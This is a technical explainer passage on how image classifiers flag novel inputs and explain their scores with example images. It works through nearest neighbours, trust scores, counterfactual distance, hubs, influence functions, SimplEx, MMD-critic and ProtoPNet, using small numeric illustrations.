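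Another comparison on images is less favourable to TRUST-LAPSE. It detected new content slightly better than Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance, but reacted much more to a new source. Its AUROC was 98.9% against 96.2% in a version of the content test on CIFAR, and 87.5% against 69.4% in the source test, where lower is better. Cosine similarity alone had 98.4% and 88.0% on the two tests, so the distance added little on images.

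A related test used handwritten letters as novel images for a network trained on digits. Several letters, such as "o", "l" and "z", look like digits. Leaving those letters out raised the AUROC of TRUST-LAPSE from 96.1% to 98.6% and that of softmax confidence from 89.5% to 92.1%. If the network labels a handwritten "o" as 0, the nearest reference images will be zeros that look just like it, and no choice of example images can show that the writer meant a letter.

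### Comparing a window of recent images

TRUST-LAPSE also checks for changes over time, because the scores of single images often differ by small margins. It uses the Mann–Whitney test to compare the scores of 25 consecutive images with those of 25 coreset images. The test counts the pairs in which a score from one group exceeds a score from the other, so dividing this count by the total number of pairs gives an AUROC for the two groups.

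Bhaskhar and colleagues simulated 1,000 streams of 10,000 inputs, each switching between familiar and novel data at regular intervals. For images, the system decided correctly on nearly 99% of inputs in more than 95% of the streams. A late response didn't count as an error if the system detected the change within one window.

The window detects lasting changes well, such as a dirty lens, but it can easily miss a single odd image. If one of the 25 recent images is a fox that scores above the whole coreset and the rest are ordinary, the expected share of pairs in which the recent image scores higher rises only from 50% to 52%. To explain an alert, an operator can view all 25 recent images next to the 25 from the coreset, which may reveal a slight blur or colour cast that is hard to notice in one picture.

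### The closest and farthest images of a 4

The display's main example is the handwritten 4 with a trust score of 0.97. Bhaskhar and colleagues describe both the closest and the farthest coreset images as samples of the class "4", so the farthest images are apparently unusual 4s, not other digits.

The farthest images were a later addition. The first version of the paper only advised practitioners to compare a flagged image with the closest coreset images and look for differences.

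Other examples in the paper have plausible scores. A correctly classified 8 has a trust score of 0.95, an 8 mistaken for a 7 has 0.44, and a sunflower labelled "deer" has 0.29. These selected cases illustrate the score, but they don't test whether the farthest images help to explain it.

The explanation for the 4 contrasts the new digit with poorly trusted samples, so it depends on treating "farthest from the new image" and "least trusted" as the same thing. They coincide for the 4 but not in general, and "least similar" has a third possible meaning.

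### Three meanings of "least similar"

The least similar image could be any of the following:

- the reference image farthest from the input;
- the reference image with the lowest trust score of its own;
- the closest reference image from another class, which is the nearest unlike neighbour.

To see how they differ, suppose the reference set has four images, with the one-number embeddings 0, 1, 2 and 10. The image at 2 shows a cat. The others show dogs, and the dog at 10 is an unusual breed. The program scores each reference image by its distance from the nearest other reference image. That distance is 1 for the images at 0, 1 and 2, and 8 for the image at 10, which is therefore the least trusted.

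The classifier labels three new photographs "dog". The first lies at 1.5, close to known images. The second lies at 4, in a gap with no known images, and the third lies at 9.

| New image | Closest image | Farthest image | Least trusted image | Nearest unlike neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 and 2, at a distance of 0.5 | 10, at 8.5 | 10 | 2, at 0.5 |
| 4 | 2, at 2 | 10, at 6 | 10 | 2, at 2 |
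| 9 | 10, at 1 | 0, at 9 | 10 | 2, at 7 |

As the input photograph moves from 1.5 to 4, its distance to the closest image quadruples from 0.5 to 2, so it becomes more isolated. The farthest image stays the same, and its distance shrinks from 8.5 to 6. A viewer who took a large contrast with the farthest image as reassurance would therefore trust the isolated photograph less, but for the wrong reason. On a line, the farthest image is always one of the two at the ends. Here it is the dog at 10 for every input below 5 and the dog at 0 for every input above 5.

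Real embeddings have more dimensions and more possible farthest images, but they have the same basic weakness. Every image of an ordinary dog is very different from some other image in the reference set, and so is an image of a fox. If the viewer would see much the same contrast for a familiar image and a novel one, the contrast does not help them tell which kind they are looking at.

The least trusted image doesn't depend on the input. It is the dog at 10 in every row, including the last, where it is also the closest image. The explanation given for the 4 would contradict itself there, because the new image would closely resemble the least trusted sample.

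The nearest unlike neighbour is the most useful of the three for judging the label. The cat at 2 is closer to the photograph at 4 than any dog is, which is good reason to doubt the label "dog". The cat is also the most similar image in the reference set, so calling it "least similar" would badly mislead the viewer. A clearer caption would be "closest image from another class".

The farthest and least trusted images can still help the engineer who maintains the reference set. If the same image is the farthest for thousands of inputs, it may be mislabelled or damaged. Bhaskhar and colleagues suggest that practitioners remove bad samples from the coreset and add more representative ones when TRUST-LAPSE flags predictions they know are reliable.

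### Novelty from the distance to other classes

Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, use unlike neighbours both to detect novel images and to explain the result. Their detector relies on the idea that novel images tend to lie near a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. For each class other than the predicted one, the program finds a counterfactual, a nearby embedding that the network would assign to that class. The score is the average distance to these counterfactuals, divided by the distance to the average training embedding:

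S(x) = average over other classes y of ‖c_y − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

Here z is the image's embedding, c_y is the counterfactual for class y, and μ is the average embedding of all training images. A low score means the image is probably novel. For example, suppose the embeddings of a dog image and a fox image are both 10 units from μ. If the dog's counterfactuals for "cat" and "rabbit" are 4 and 6 units away from its embedding, its score is 5/10 = 0.5. If the fox's are 2 and 3 units away, its score is 2.5/10 = 0.25.

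Stoica and colleagues find counterfactuals in two ways. NNCE uses the nearest training image with a different predicted class. NICE copies some entries of that image's embedding into the new image's embedding, which can give a closer counterfactual. The average score with NICE was 0.14 for ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.07 for SVHN's house numbers, compared with 0.32 and 0.19 with NNCE.

The division gives a misleading score to an image that is very far from all the others. Its distances to the nearest image from any class and to the training average are almost equal, so its score with NNCE approaches 1. That is well above the 0.32 of an ordinary image, so the detector would classify it as familiar. The error may be rare in practice, since novel images tend to have short embeddings, but a check on absolute distance would prevent it.

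The table compares their detector with softmax confidence, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, and fDBD, a faster detector that estimates the distance to each decision boundary. All use a ResNet-18, and each number is an average over four collections of novel images.

| Training data | Softmax: AUROC / FPR95 | Nearest neighbours: AUROC / FPR95 | fDBD: AUROC / FPR95 | Counterfactual distance: AUROC / FPR95 |
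|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.68% / 31.54% | 93.07% / 24.07% | 93.16% / 23.81% | 93.50% / 25.80% (NICE) |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.32% / 56.98% | 82.90% / 53.33% | 81.95% / 51.42% | 97.05% / 13.79% (NNCE) |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.01% / 45.28% | 89.08% / 38.95% | 90.21% / 35.01% | 92.55% / 33.55% (NNCE) |

The paper gives 89.24% as the nearest-neighbour detector's average AUROC on CIFAR-10, but its four separate results (92.77%, 94.57%, 93.16% and 91.77%) average 93.07%, the figure in the table. This correction reduces counterfactual distance's AUROC lead over nearest neighbours from 4.3 points to 0.4. Nearest neighbours have the lower FPR95.

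The result on CIFAR-100 is far better than any other detector's. Stoica and colleagues suggest that a hundred classes give the score more boundaries to measure. But with just the 25 most probable alternative classes, FPR95 rose only to 14.93%, so most of the boundaries contributed little. Using 25 classes also cut the time per image from 8.74 to 2.24 milliseconds.

NICE did better on CIFAR-10, and NNCE did better on CIFAR-100. An engineer has to choose between them before seeing any novel images, so the better result in each row somewhat overstates the performance to expect in practice. With NNCE, the figures for CIFAR-10 are 91.26% and 29.47%.

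On ImageNet-200, the detector's lead in FPR95 comes entirely from one collection of web photographs, OpenImage-O, where it accepted only 1.55% of novel images. On the other three collections it accepted an average of 44.2%, compared with 37.6% for fDBD. On one of these, the near-OOD collection SSB-hard, it accepted 73.6%.

### An 8 among the 2s and 3s

To illustrate the explanations, Stoica and colleagues trained a small network on the MNIST digits 0 to 5 and treated 6 to 9 as novel. The network classified 98% of the known digits correctly. The detector had an AUROC of 89.20% and an FPR95 of 44.26%, meaning that when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known digits, it also accepts 44.26% of the novel ones.

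In the first example, the network labels an 8 as a 3. The display shows the nearest like neighbours (the closest 3s), followed by the closest images from each other class in order of distance. The 3s don't look much like the 8. The closest 2s are nearer to it in latent space than the 3s, but they don't match it well either. Stoica and colleagues conclude that a viewer can recognise the 8 as new because it matches none of the images.

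The second example is an oddly written 5 that the network labels as 0. Its nearest like neighbours are zeros, which look quite different from it, while its nearest unlike neighbours are 5s, which look similar to it. Here the viewer can recover the correct label.

In both cases, an image from another class is closer than any image of the predicted class, so Jiang and colleagues' trust score would be below 1 for both. The viewer could not tell a new kind of object from an ordinary mistake by this score alone. The viewer has to judge whether the closest image from another class is a good match or only a better match than the images of the predicted class.

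That judgement is easy for digits because everyone can recognise an 8. A viewer may not know which differences matter in images of plankton or cells, where an explanation would be most valuable. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that they have only case studies and have not yet run user studies.

The display would also be less helpful for the fox. Its nearest unlike neighbours might be orange cats that are farther away than the Shiba Inus and look less like the fox, so both rows would support the label "dog". Unlike neighbours can reveal a novel image that falls between classes, but not one well inside a class.

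### Distance concentration

When images are compared in many dimensions, the nearest image can be only slightly closer than the farthest, even though a display that ranks them by distance suggests that the first is a much better match than the last. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999) that if the spread of distances becomes negligible compared with their average as dimensions are added, the distances to the nearest and farthest points become nearly equal. This effect is called distance concentration.

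The condition holds, for example, when every entry of an embedding is an independent random number. A squared distance is then a sum of m independent terms, where m is the number of entries. Its average grows in proportion to m but its spread only in proportion to √m, so the relative spread shrinks as 1/√m. If the numbers come from the same bell curve, distances vary by about half of their average with 2 entries, by about 3% with 512 and by about 1% with 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR image. Among 1,000 reference images with 512-entry embeddings, the farthest would be only about a fifth farther away than the nearest.

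In real embeddings, however, the entries are correlated, and training gathers images of the same class together. Beyer and colleagues note that nearest neighbours can remain meaningful when the data form clusters and the new point falls in one of them, or when the data vary in only a few underlying dimensions. A dog's distance to other dogs may then be much smaller than its distance to any cat. But distances within the cluster of dogs may still be nearly equal, so the choice of "most similar dog" can depend on tiny differences that a slightly different training run would reverse.

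An engineer can check for this by printing the distances next to the pictures. If the ten nearest dog images are between 7.9 and 8.1 units away and the average dog image is at 8.5, the display is hardly more informative than ten dog images picked at random. If the nearest ten are between 2 and 3 units away, the ranking has selected images that are much closer than average.

### Hubs

High dimensions can also cause the same few images to appear repeatedly. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point in a dataset was among the k nearest neighbours of other points. As the number of dimensions grew, a few points, called hubs, became neighbours of a great many others, while many points were neighbours of few or none.

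They attribute hubs to where they lie in the data. A point near the centre of the data, or of a cluster, is on average slightly closer to all the other points than an outlying point is. This hardly matters in a few dimensions, where each point has close neighbours in its own region. In many dimensions, distances are nearly equal, so being slightly closer is enough to put a central point on many lists of nearest neighbours. Dividing embeddings by their length does not remove the effect, because images whose direction is close to the average direction are then slightly closer to the others.

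A hub, an image that is among the nearest neighbours of many others, can make a display look more specific than it is. Suppose one Shiba Inu lies near the centre of the dogs and appears among the nearest neighbours of huskies, poodles and the fox. A viewer who notices that the fox resembles the Shiba Inu might think the system had found a close match for this particular animal, when the same picture appears with hundreds of other predictions. A mislabelled hub can also distort many trust and credibility scores at once.

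Hubs are easy to find by counting how often each reference image appears as a neighbour of ordinary test images. If a program has 1,000 reference images and shows ten neighbours for each of 1,000 test images, each reference image should appear ten times on average. One that appears 200 times is a hub. The display could print that count beneath the image or show the next neighbour instead.

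## Whether the examples shown produced the score

A display that prints every distance and replaces every hub can still mislead if the images it shows had little effect on the score. Premise 3 requires the images shown to be the ones that produced the score. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it shows what produced a score or prediction. A simple check is to delete the displayed image from the reference set, recompute the score and see how much it changes.

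### Deleting the displayed image

Suppose the reference set contains 1,000 images of dogs, each embedded as a single number, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A new photograph lies at 16, and the classifier labels it "dog" with a softmax confidence of 0.88. The display shows the nearest reference image, a dog at 15. The next-nearest dog is at 13, the nearest cat is at 20, and the eleven nearest images are all dogs.

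| Score for the new photograph | With the dog at 15 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest reference image | 1 | 3 |
| Trust score | 4 | 1.33 |
| Dogs among the ten nearest images | 10 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the average dog | 3.00 | 3.01 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The dog at distance 15 alone determines the nearest-neighbour distance, so showing it faithfully explains that score. Removing the dog would hardly change a score based on the distance to the 1,000th neighbour.

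In a label vote, the displayed dog image supplies one of ten votes, so deleting it can change the count by at most one at each layer.

The dog at 15 affects the Mahalanobis distance only through the mean and standard deviation. Removing it moves the mean from 10 to 9.995 and the standard deviation from 2 to 1.995, so almost any other dog in its place would have given nearly the same distance. In TRUST-LAPSE, the similarity term comes from the most similar coreset image, not from the farthest images shown beside it.

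Softmax confidence doesn't change at all, since the network doesn't look up any reference images when it classifies a photograph.

The deletion check can miss an image that matters. If the reference set held two nearly identical photographs of the dog at 15, deleting one would leave the distance at 1. Deleting similar images together avoids this.

A viewer usually can't check that an example is the nearest one. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that this is hard without access to the whole set, and offers a measure that an engineer can compute instead. The measure, called consistency, is the extent to which inputs with the same example also get the same prediction. If one Shiba Inu is the nearest image for 100 photographs, and the classifier labels 60 of them "dog" and 40 "cat", the Shiba Inu doesn't explain either label. Different tests of faithfulness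 can also rank the same explanations differently, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), so a claim that a display is faithful means little without the name of the test used.

### Neighbours found after the prediction

Many displays use examples to explain a label rather than a distance. The network classifies the photograph, and a separate program then searches for similar training images. These images may illustrate the prediction well, but the search did not affect it.

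The search can at least use the features that mattered for the label. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes multiplying each entry of the embedding by its connection weight to the predicted class before measuring distances. Suppose a photograph has the embedding (4, 2), and the weights for "dog" are 1 and 0, so only the first entry counts towards that label. One training photograph of a dog has the embedding (2, 2) and another has (4, 6). The first is closer, at a distance of 2 rather than 4. After multiplication, the new photograph becomes (4, 0) and the training photographs become (2, 0) and (4, 0), so the second is an exact match. It better illustrates why the network gave "dog" a high logit, although the network would have computed the same logit without the search.

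Other selection rules choose examples that are even less connected to the score. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) chooses neighbours that represent the predicted class well. These were typically 6.87 units from the input, compared with 4.92 for plain nearest neighbours. If an engineer showed them beside a nearest-neighbour novelty score, the score would have come from different images.

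### Letting the neighbours make the prediction

Using the neighbours as the classifier guarantees that they affect the prediction. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called EBE-DNN. Like the one-layer version of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, EBE-DNN searches a single layer for the k training images most similar to the new one and predicts their most common label. Each neighbour has a weight of 1/k, and every other training image has a weight of 0.

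Dong and colleagues tested every convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the vote was more accurate than the network at every layer but one. Middle layers gave the best results on MNIST and FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, the vote matched the network's accuracy at layers 16 and 19 but did much worse at layer 15, where many neighbours belonged to other classes. The number of neighbours mattered much less than the layer. Dong and colleagues recommend using ten neighbours for CIFAR-10.

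With ten neighbours, each has a weight of 0.1, and the other 49,990 training images have none. This concentration of weight follows directly from the choice of k, although Dong and colleagues present it as a strength because a viewer can inspect everything that entered the vote. It is the same whether the vote is ten to nothing or six to four, and whether the neighbours are close or distant.

The vote and the network can also disagree on individual images even when their accuracy is similar. If both are right 90% of the time, they could give different labels to as many as 20% of images. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023), which fits simple classifiers to a network's embeddings in the same way, states that the examples faithfully explain the simple classifier and not the original network. An engineer who wants this guarantee therefore has to use the vote's label as the system's answer. If the system uses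 the network's label instead, the ten images are again neighbours found afterwards.

Dong and colleagues also inferred the network's reasons from the pictures. Six of the ten neighbours of a blue car were blue, which they took as a sign that colour played a secondary role. The pictures can't establish this, just as the pictures of basketball players couldn't show which of their common features had mattered. To test it, an engineer would have to recolour the car and see whether the vote changed.

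### Rebuilding an embedding from examples

Equal weights don't reflect how much each example resembles the input. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, developed SimplEx, which gives each reference image its own weight. The program looks for the mixture of reference embeddings that comes closest to the new image's embedding h:

ĥ = Σ over reference images c of w_c · h_c

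The weights w_c lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The residual is the remaining error, ‖h − ĥ‖. A large residual suggests that the image is novel.

In an example with three reference images, dog A is at (0, 0), dog B is at (8, 0) and a cat is at (0, 8). Their mixtures fill the triangle between them.

- A photograph at (4, 2) lies inside the triangle. Weights of 0.25 for dog A, 0.5 for dog B and 0.25 for the cat rebuild it exactly, so the residual is 0.
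- A photograph at (4, −3) lies outside. The closest mixture is half dog A and half dog B, at (4, 0), so the residual is 3.

The same weights apply to the logits, because the output layer is linear. Suppose the logit for "dog" exceeds the logit for "cat" by 4 − x/4 − y, where (x, y) is the embedding. This gap is 4 for dog A, 2 for dog B and −4 for the cat. The mixture for the first photograph gives 0.25 · 4 + 0.5 · 2 + 0.25 · (−4) = 1, which matches the gap the network computes. For the second photograph the mixture gives 3, but the network computes 6, so the two dogs account for only half of the gap. The residual is therefore also a sign that the examples may not explain the prediction.

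Crabbé and colleagues tested the mixtures on MNIST with 1,000 reference digits. A mixture of about five digits rebuilt an embedding and its logits almost perfectly. Averaging the nearest neighbours was less accurate, and adding more neighbours made it worse because the extra ones were irrelevant.

The test of the residual as a novelty signal used medical records instead of images. The reference set contained American prostate cancer patients, and the test set mixed 100 other Americans with 100 British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. The residual picked out the British patients more reliably than the nearest-neighbour methods did. The British patients differed from the Americans in their characteristics but had the same possible outcomes, so the result is only weak evidence about new classes such as foxes.

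An image can be novel even if its residual is 0. In the earlier example, the fox's embedding lay midway between those of side views and front views of dogs, so a mixture of the two would reproduce it exactly, even though no training image was nearby.

More than one set of weights can correctly describe where an embedding lies. If a fourth reference image is at (8, 8), a photograph at (4, 4) is halfway between dog A and that image, and also halfway between dog B and the cat. Two displays with no pictures in common would then explain the photograph equally well. Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture might not be unique.

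The choice of reference set matters too. In one of their cases, the model gave a British patient the wrong prognosis. The American reference patients in the mixture had similar features, and the model had been right about all of them, so the prediction looked sound. When the reference patients were British, the model had also been wrong about the one with the largest role. The model and its prediction were the same in both displays.

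### Images that shaped the network

The deletion check did not change the encoder, but the dog at 15 may also have helped to train it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask which training images are most responsible for a prediction through their effect on training. The direct test is to retrain the network without one image and measure how much the loss, the quantity that training minimises, rises on the new photograph. A positive influence means that the training image helped.

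CIFAR-10 would require 50,000 retrainings, so Koh and Liang estimate the effect with influence functions:

influence of training image i on the new photograph ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here g and gᵢ are gradients, each listing how the loss on one image would change if each of the network's weights increased slightly. H is the Hessian matrix, which describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. If two images have similar gradients, small weight changes that reduce the loss on one also reduce it on the other.

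A training image can be close to the test image without having much influence on the result. If the network classifies a training dog with near certainty, that image's gradient is close to zero, so its estimated influence is small even if it is the nearest neighbour. *TRAK* (2023) proposes another method, also called TRAK, for estimating the effect of training examples. In one of the paper's examples, the nearest neighbour under CLIP had a negative score, meaning that it worked against the result it appeared to support. In the main test, the researchers deleted 400 training examples, retrained a CLIP model, and measured how well it still matched an image with its caption. Deleting the examples TRAK had selected lowered the cosine similarity between image and caption by 0.36. Deleting the 400 nearest neighbours lowered it by only 0.11, so closeness was a poor guide to which examples contributed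 most.

*GUDA* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that generate images. CLIP similarity was sometimes competitive at ranking groups of training images by their contribution, but it was usually worse at identifying the group that contributed most.

Influence functions are approximations, and their accuracy for deep networks is disputed. *IMU* (2025) cites an earlier study by Basu and colleagues, which found that the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining, but adds that later researchers have defended the method. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the effect being estimated is also unstable, because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance, and that deleting one example can miss the effect of a group.

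Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on language models. They trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions identified the same sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. The same design would work for images, since an engineer could withhold all images of Shiba Inus from training, though the results may not carry over.

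Representer points, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, split a logit exactly into contributions from the training images. Each contribution is the dot product of the training image's embedding and the classified image's embedding, multiplied by a weight for the training image. With a weight of 0.5 and a dot product of 8, a training image of a dog adds 4 to the logit for "dog". Weights are positive for training images with the logit's label and negative for all others. They are further from zero when the network is less confident about the training image, so a typical image of a dog adds little, as with influence functions.

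The split is exact only if training has fully converged and included a penalty on large weights in the output layer. It also treats the encoder as fixed, so it can't show which images led the network to recognise fur. When Crabbé and colleagues compared the split with SimplEx on MNIST, the split's estimates of the network's output were worse than guessing the average output. But they applied it to a sample of 1,000 images, whereas the theorem adds up contributions from the whole training set, so the comparison put the split at a disadvantage.

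### Three tests for similarity-based explanations

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) used three tests, which they describe as minimal requirements, to compare ways of choosing the most relevant training image.

1. **Model randomisation.** The program ranks the training images by relevance to a new image, first with a trained network and then with one whose weights are random. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the ranking ignores what the network has learned.
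2. **Identical class.** The top-ranked training image should belong to the predicted class.
3. **Identical subclass.** Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained a network to separate those. If cats and frogs both belong to class A, the top-ranked image for a cat should still be a cat.

The first test measures faithfulness, while the other two measure plausibility, or whether the explanation would convince a user. The percentages are success rates averaged over two image, two text and two tabular datasets.

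| Measure of relevance | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Distance between raw inputs has to fail the randomisation test because it doesn't use the network. Similarity over all hidden layers failed mainly because of a few datasets. On MNIST, its rankings from the trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.78.

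Influence functions passed the randomisation test but did badly on the other two. With a small network on CIFAR-10, the top-ranked image belonged to the predicted class only 10% of the time, no better than picking one of the ten classes at random. Hanawa and colleagues traced this to a few training images with very large gradients. Suppose the new photograph has the gradient (2, 1), a similar dog in the training set has (3, 1) and an odd truck has (30, −20). Ignoring the Hessian, the dog's influence is 2·3 + 1·1 = 7 and the truck's is 2·30 − 1·20 = 40, so the truck ranks first. It would rank high for many other photographs too, much like a hub. Cosine similarity removes the effect of gradient length and gives 0.99 for the dog and 0.50 for the truck.

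Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests. But its near-perfect score on the class test comes partly from how the measure is defined. The gradient depends on the label as well as the image, and they show for a simple linear classifier that this tends to raise the similarity between images with the same label.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that a ranking depends on the network's weights. For example, a program could shuffle the training images using a random number generator seeded with the weights. Its ranking would change completely with a different network, so it would pass the test without explaining the score.

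A faithful display can fail the class test. For the oddly written 5 that a network labelled 0, the nearby 5s that lower the trust score would fail, while a program that always showed a zero would pass. Influence functions may fail for a similar reason, since an image from another class can help shape the boundary that decides a prediction. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) still uses both the class and subclass tests as basic checks, and they are reasonable for displays meant to support a correct label. Hanawa and colleagues say that their tests cover only limited aspects of faithfulness and plausibility.

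### Which features made two images close

Even when a displayed image set the score, the viewer may not know which of its features mattered. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per feature, so a program could highlight the features with the smallest differences. But many of those features would match in almost any pair of images, as the black corners do in MNIST digits.

Comparing the nearest images from two classes removes these uninformative matches. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) rewrites a nearest-neighbour classifier as a small neural network that makes the same decisions. Each unit in the network's first layer compares one image from each class. For a dog and a cat, the unit computes the input's squared distance to the cat minus its squared distance to the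 dog, and a positive result favours "dog".

Suppose a photograph is at (5, 1), the nearest dog at (5, 4) and the nearest cat at (1, 2).

| Feature | Squared difference from the cat | Squared difference from the dog | Support for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | −8 |
| Total | 17 | 9 | 8 |

The photograph is closer to the dog overall only because of the first feature, since on the second it is closer to the cat. A feature with the same value in the dog and the cat, such as a black corner, would have a support of 0.

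With more neighbours, the method of Bley and colleagues averages over several pairs and slightly adjusts how it divides the total. They checked the results by removing features in order of their supposed importance and recording how soon the predicted class flipped. The score runs from −1 to 1, and lower is better. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, their method scored 0.19, SHAP, a widely used general method, scored 0.85, and removing one feature at a time scored 0.88. On BreastMNIST, a set of breast ultrasound images, the scores were 0.27, 0.73 and 0.72, in the same order. Their method did best on 9 of the 11 datasets for nearest-neighbour classifiers, with its largest leads on these two.

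These classifiers compared the input features directly. If the score were computed from embeddings, the same calculation would highlight entries of the embedding. A viewer can't see those entries, so a program would also have to trace them back through the encoder to the pixels.

SimplEx includes such a step, which estimates how much each pixel of a reference image contributes to the mixture by following the embedding as a baseline image gradually changes into the reference image. Crabbé and colleagues blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in 500 reference digits and measured how much worse the mixtures became. When they blacked out only a few pixels, the mixtures worsened more than with pixels chosen by an established method called Integrated Gradients. With many pixels, the two methods had about the same effect.

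A similar approach works for influence. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the researchers added a small patch to some of the dogs in CIFAR-10's training images, trained a network, and then put the same patch on test images of ships. They then computed which pixels were responsible for the influence in the training images that did most to push a ship towards the wrong label. As the share of patched dogs grew, more of these pixels fell inside the patch. The researchers knew the right answer in advance because they had planted the patch, which is seldom possible when a viewer asks why a fox looks like a Shiba Inu.

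## Prototypes: typical examples that represent a class or a part

An engineer can also build the examples into the classifier, so that deleting one changes the prediction. Researchers call these examples prototypes, but they also use the word for class averages and for typical images that a program selects to summarise a dataset. The caption "prototype" is therefore ambiguous.

The four dogs from an earlier example illustrate the difference. The side views have the embeddings (4, 3) and (8, 6), the front views have (4, −3) and (8, −6), and a new photograph lies at (7, 5).

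| Example | Embedding | Real image? | Changes with the new photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | (8, 6) | Yes | Yes |
| Class mean | (6, 0) | No | No |
| Selected typical image | (4, 3) | Yes | No |
| Learned prototype | (5, 4), for instance | Only if moved onto one | No |

The typical image here is the dog with the smallest total distance to the other three, though the front view at (4, −3) ties with it. The learned prototype is a vector that training adjusts together with the network's weights, so it can end up at a point where there is no image.

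Only the nearest neighbour depends on the new photograph. The other three would be the same for every dog and for the fox, so a viewer learns about a particular image only from how well it matches them. But a person can inspect a few dozen prototypes before anyone uses the system, and could hardly inspect 50,000 training images.

### MMD-critic: typical images and criticisms

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) summarises a dataset with two sets of real images. Prototypes show what most of the data look like, and criticisms are images that the prototypes represent badly. Kim and colleagues include criticisms because people tend to over-generalise from typical examples.

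Their method, MMD-critic, needs a similarity k between any two images, which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. It gives a set S of prototypes, chosen from n images, the score

J(S) = 2/(n·|S|) · Σ over images i and prototypes j of k(i, j) − 1/|S|² · Σ over prototypes i and j of k(i, j)

where |S| is the number of prototypes. The first term rewards prototypes that resemble many images, and the second penalises prototypes that resemble each other. The program starts with no prototypes and keeps adding the image that raises the score most.

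Suppose a collection has ten photographs of dogs: four from the side, four from the front and two in costumes. The similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between groups, and the program may choose two prototypes.

| Prototypes | Reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two side views | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| A side view and a dog in a costume | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A side view and a front view | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

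The program chooses a side view and a front view. To find criticisms, it computes the witness function for every remaining image. This function is the image's average similarity to the whole dataset minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A side view gets 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and so does a front view. A dog in a costume gets 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, the largest absolute value, so it becomes a criticism. An extra term rewards variety and keeps the program from choosing both costumed dogs. Because the program uses the absolute value of the witness function, it can also choose an image of a kind that the prototypes over-represent.

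The method selected similar pictures from ImageNet. Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces the results for two dog breeds in slides with the same title. The criticisms included dogs in costumes, dogs in motion and a black-and-white photograph.

The program chooses criticisms by comparing the dataset with the prototypes before any new photograph arrives, so a criticism is not defined by its dissimilarity to an input. If the new photograph shows a dog in a costume, the criticism may be the most similar image in the dataset. Criticisms also don't have to be rare. Images in a group that the prototypes miss have larger witness values than a lone outlier. If a picture unlike all the others replaced one of the two costumed dogs, that picture and the remaining costumed dog would each have a witness value of only 0.1.

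Criticisms could keep a viewer from mistaking an unusual dog for a novel animal. Someone who has seen only a side view and a front view might reject a dog in a costume, and the criticism shows that such dogs belong to the class. But criticisms could also lead the viewer to mistake the fox for a dog, because the viewer learns from them to accept animals that don't look like typical dogs. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, people sorted new images into groups more accurately with prototypes and criticisms (87.5%) than with prototypes alone (75%), but only four people took part.

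MMD-critic doesn't need a classifier, so the images it selects can't explain a label unless someone links them to one. Kim and colleagues measured similarity between images using raw pixels for handwritten digits and embeddings with 2,048 entries for ImageNet. This choice matters because if a novelty score uses embeddings, prototypes selected by their pixels would describe a different space from the one used to compute the score.

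### How ProtoPNet classifies by parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That*. The network classifies an image solely by comparing parts of it with learned prototypes. They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a new photograph in four steps.

1. The encoder turns a picture 224 pixels on a side into a 7-by-7 grid. Each of the 49 cells contains the embedding of one patch of the picture, with 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
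2. The network has ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. Each is a vector of the same length as a patch embedding. It compares every prototype with all 49 patches.
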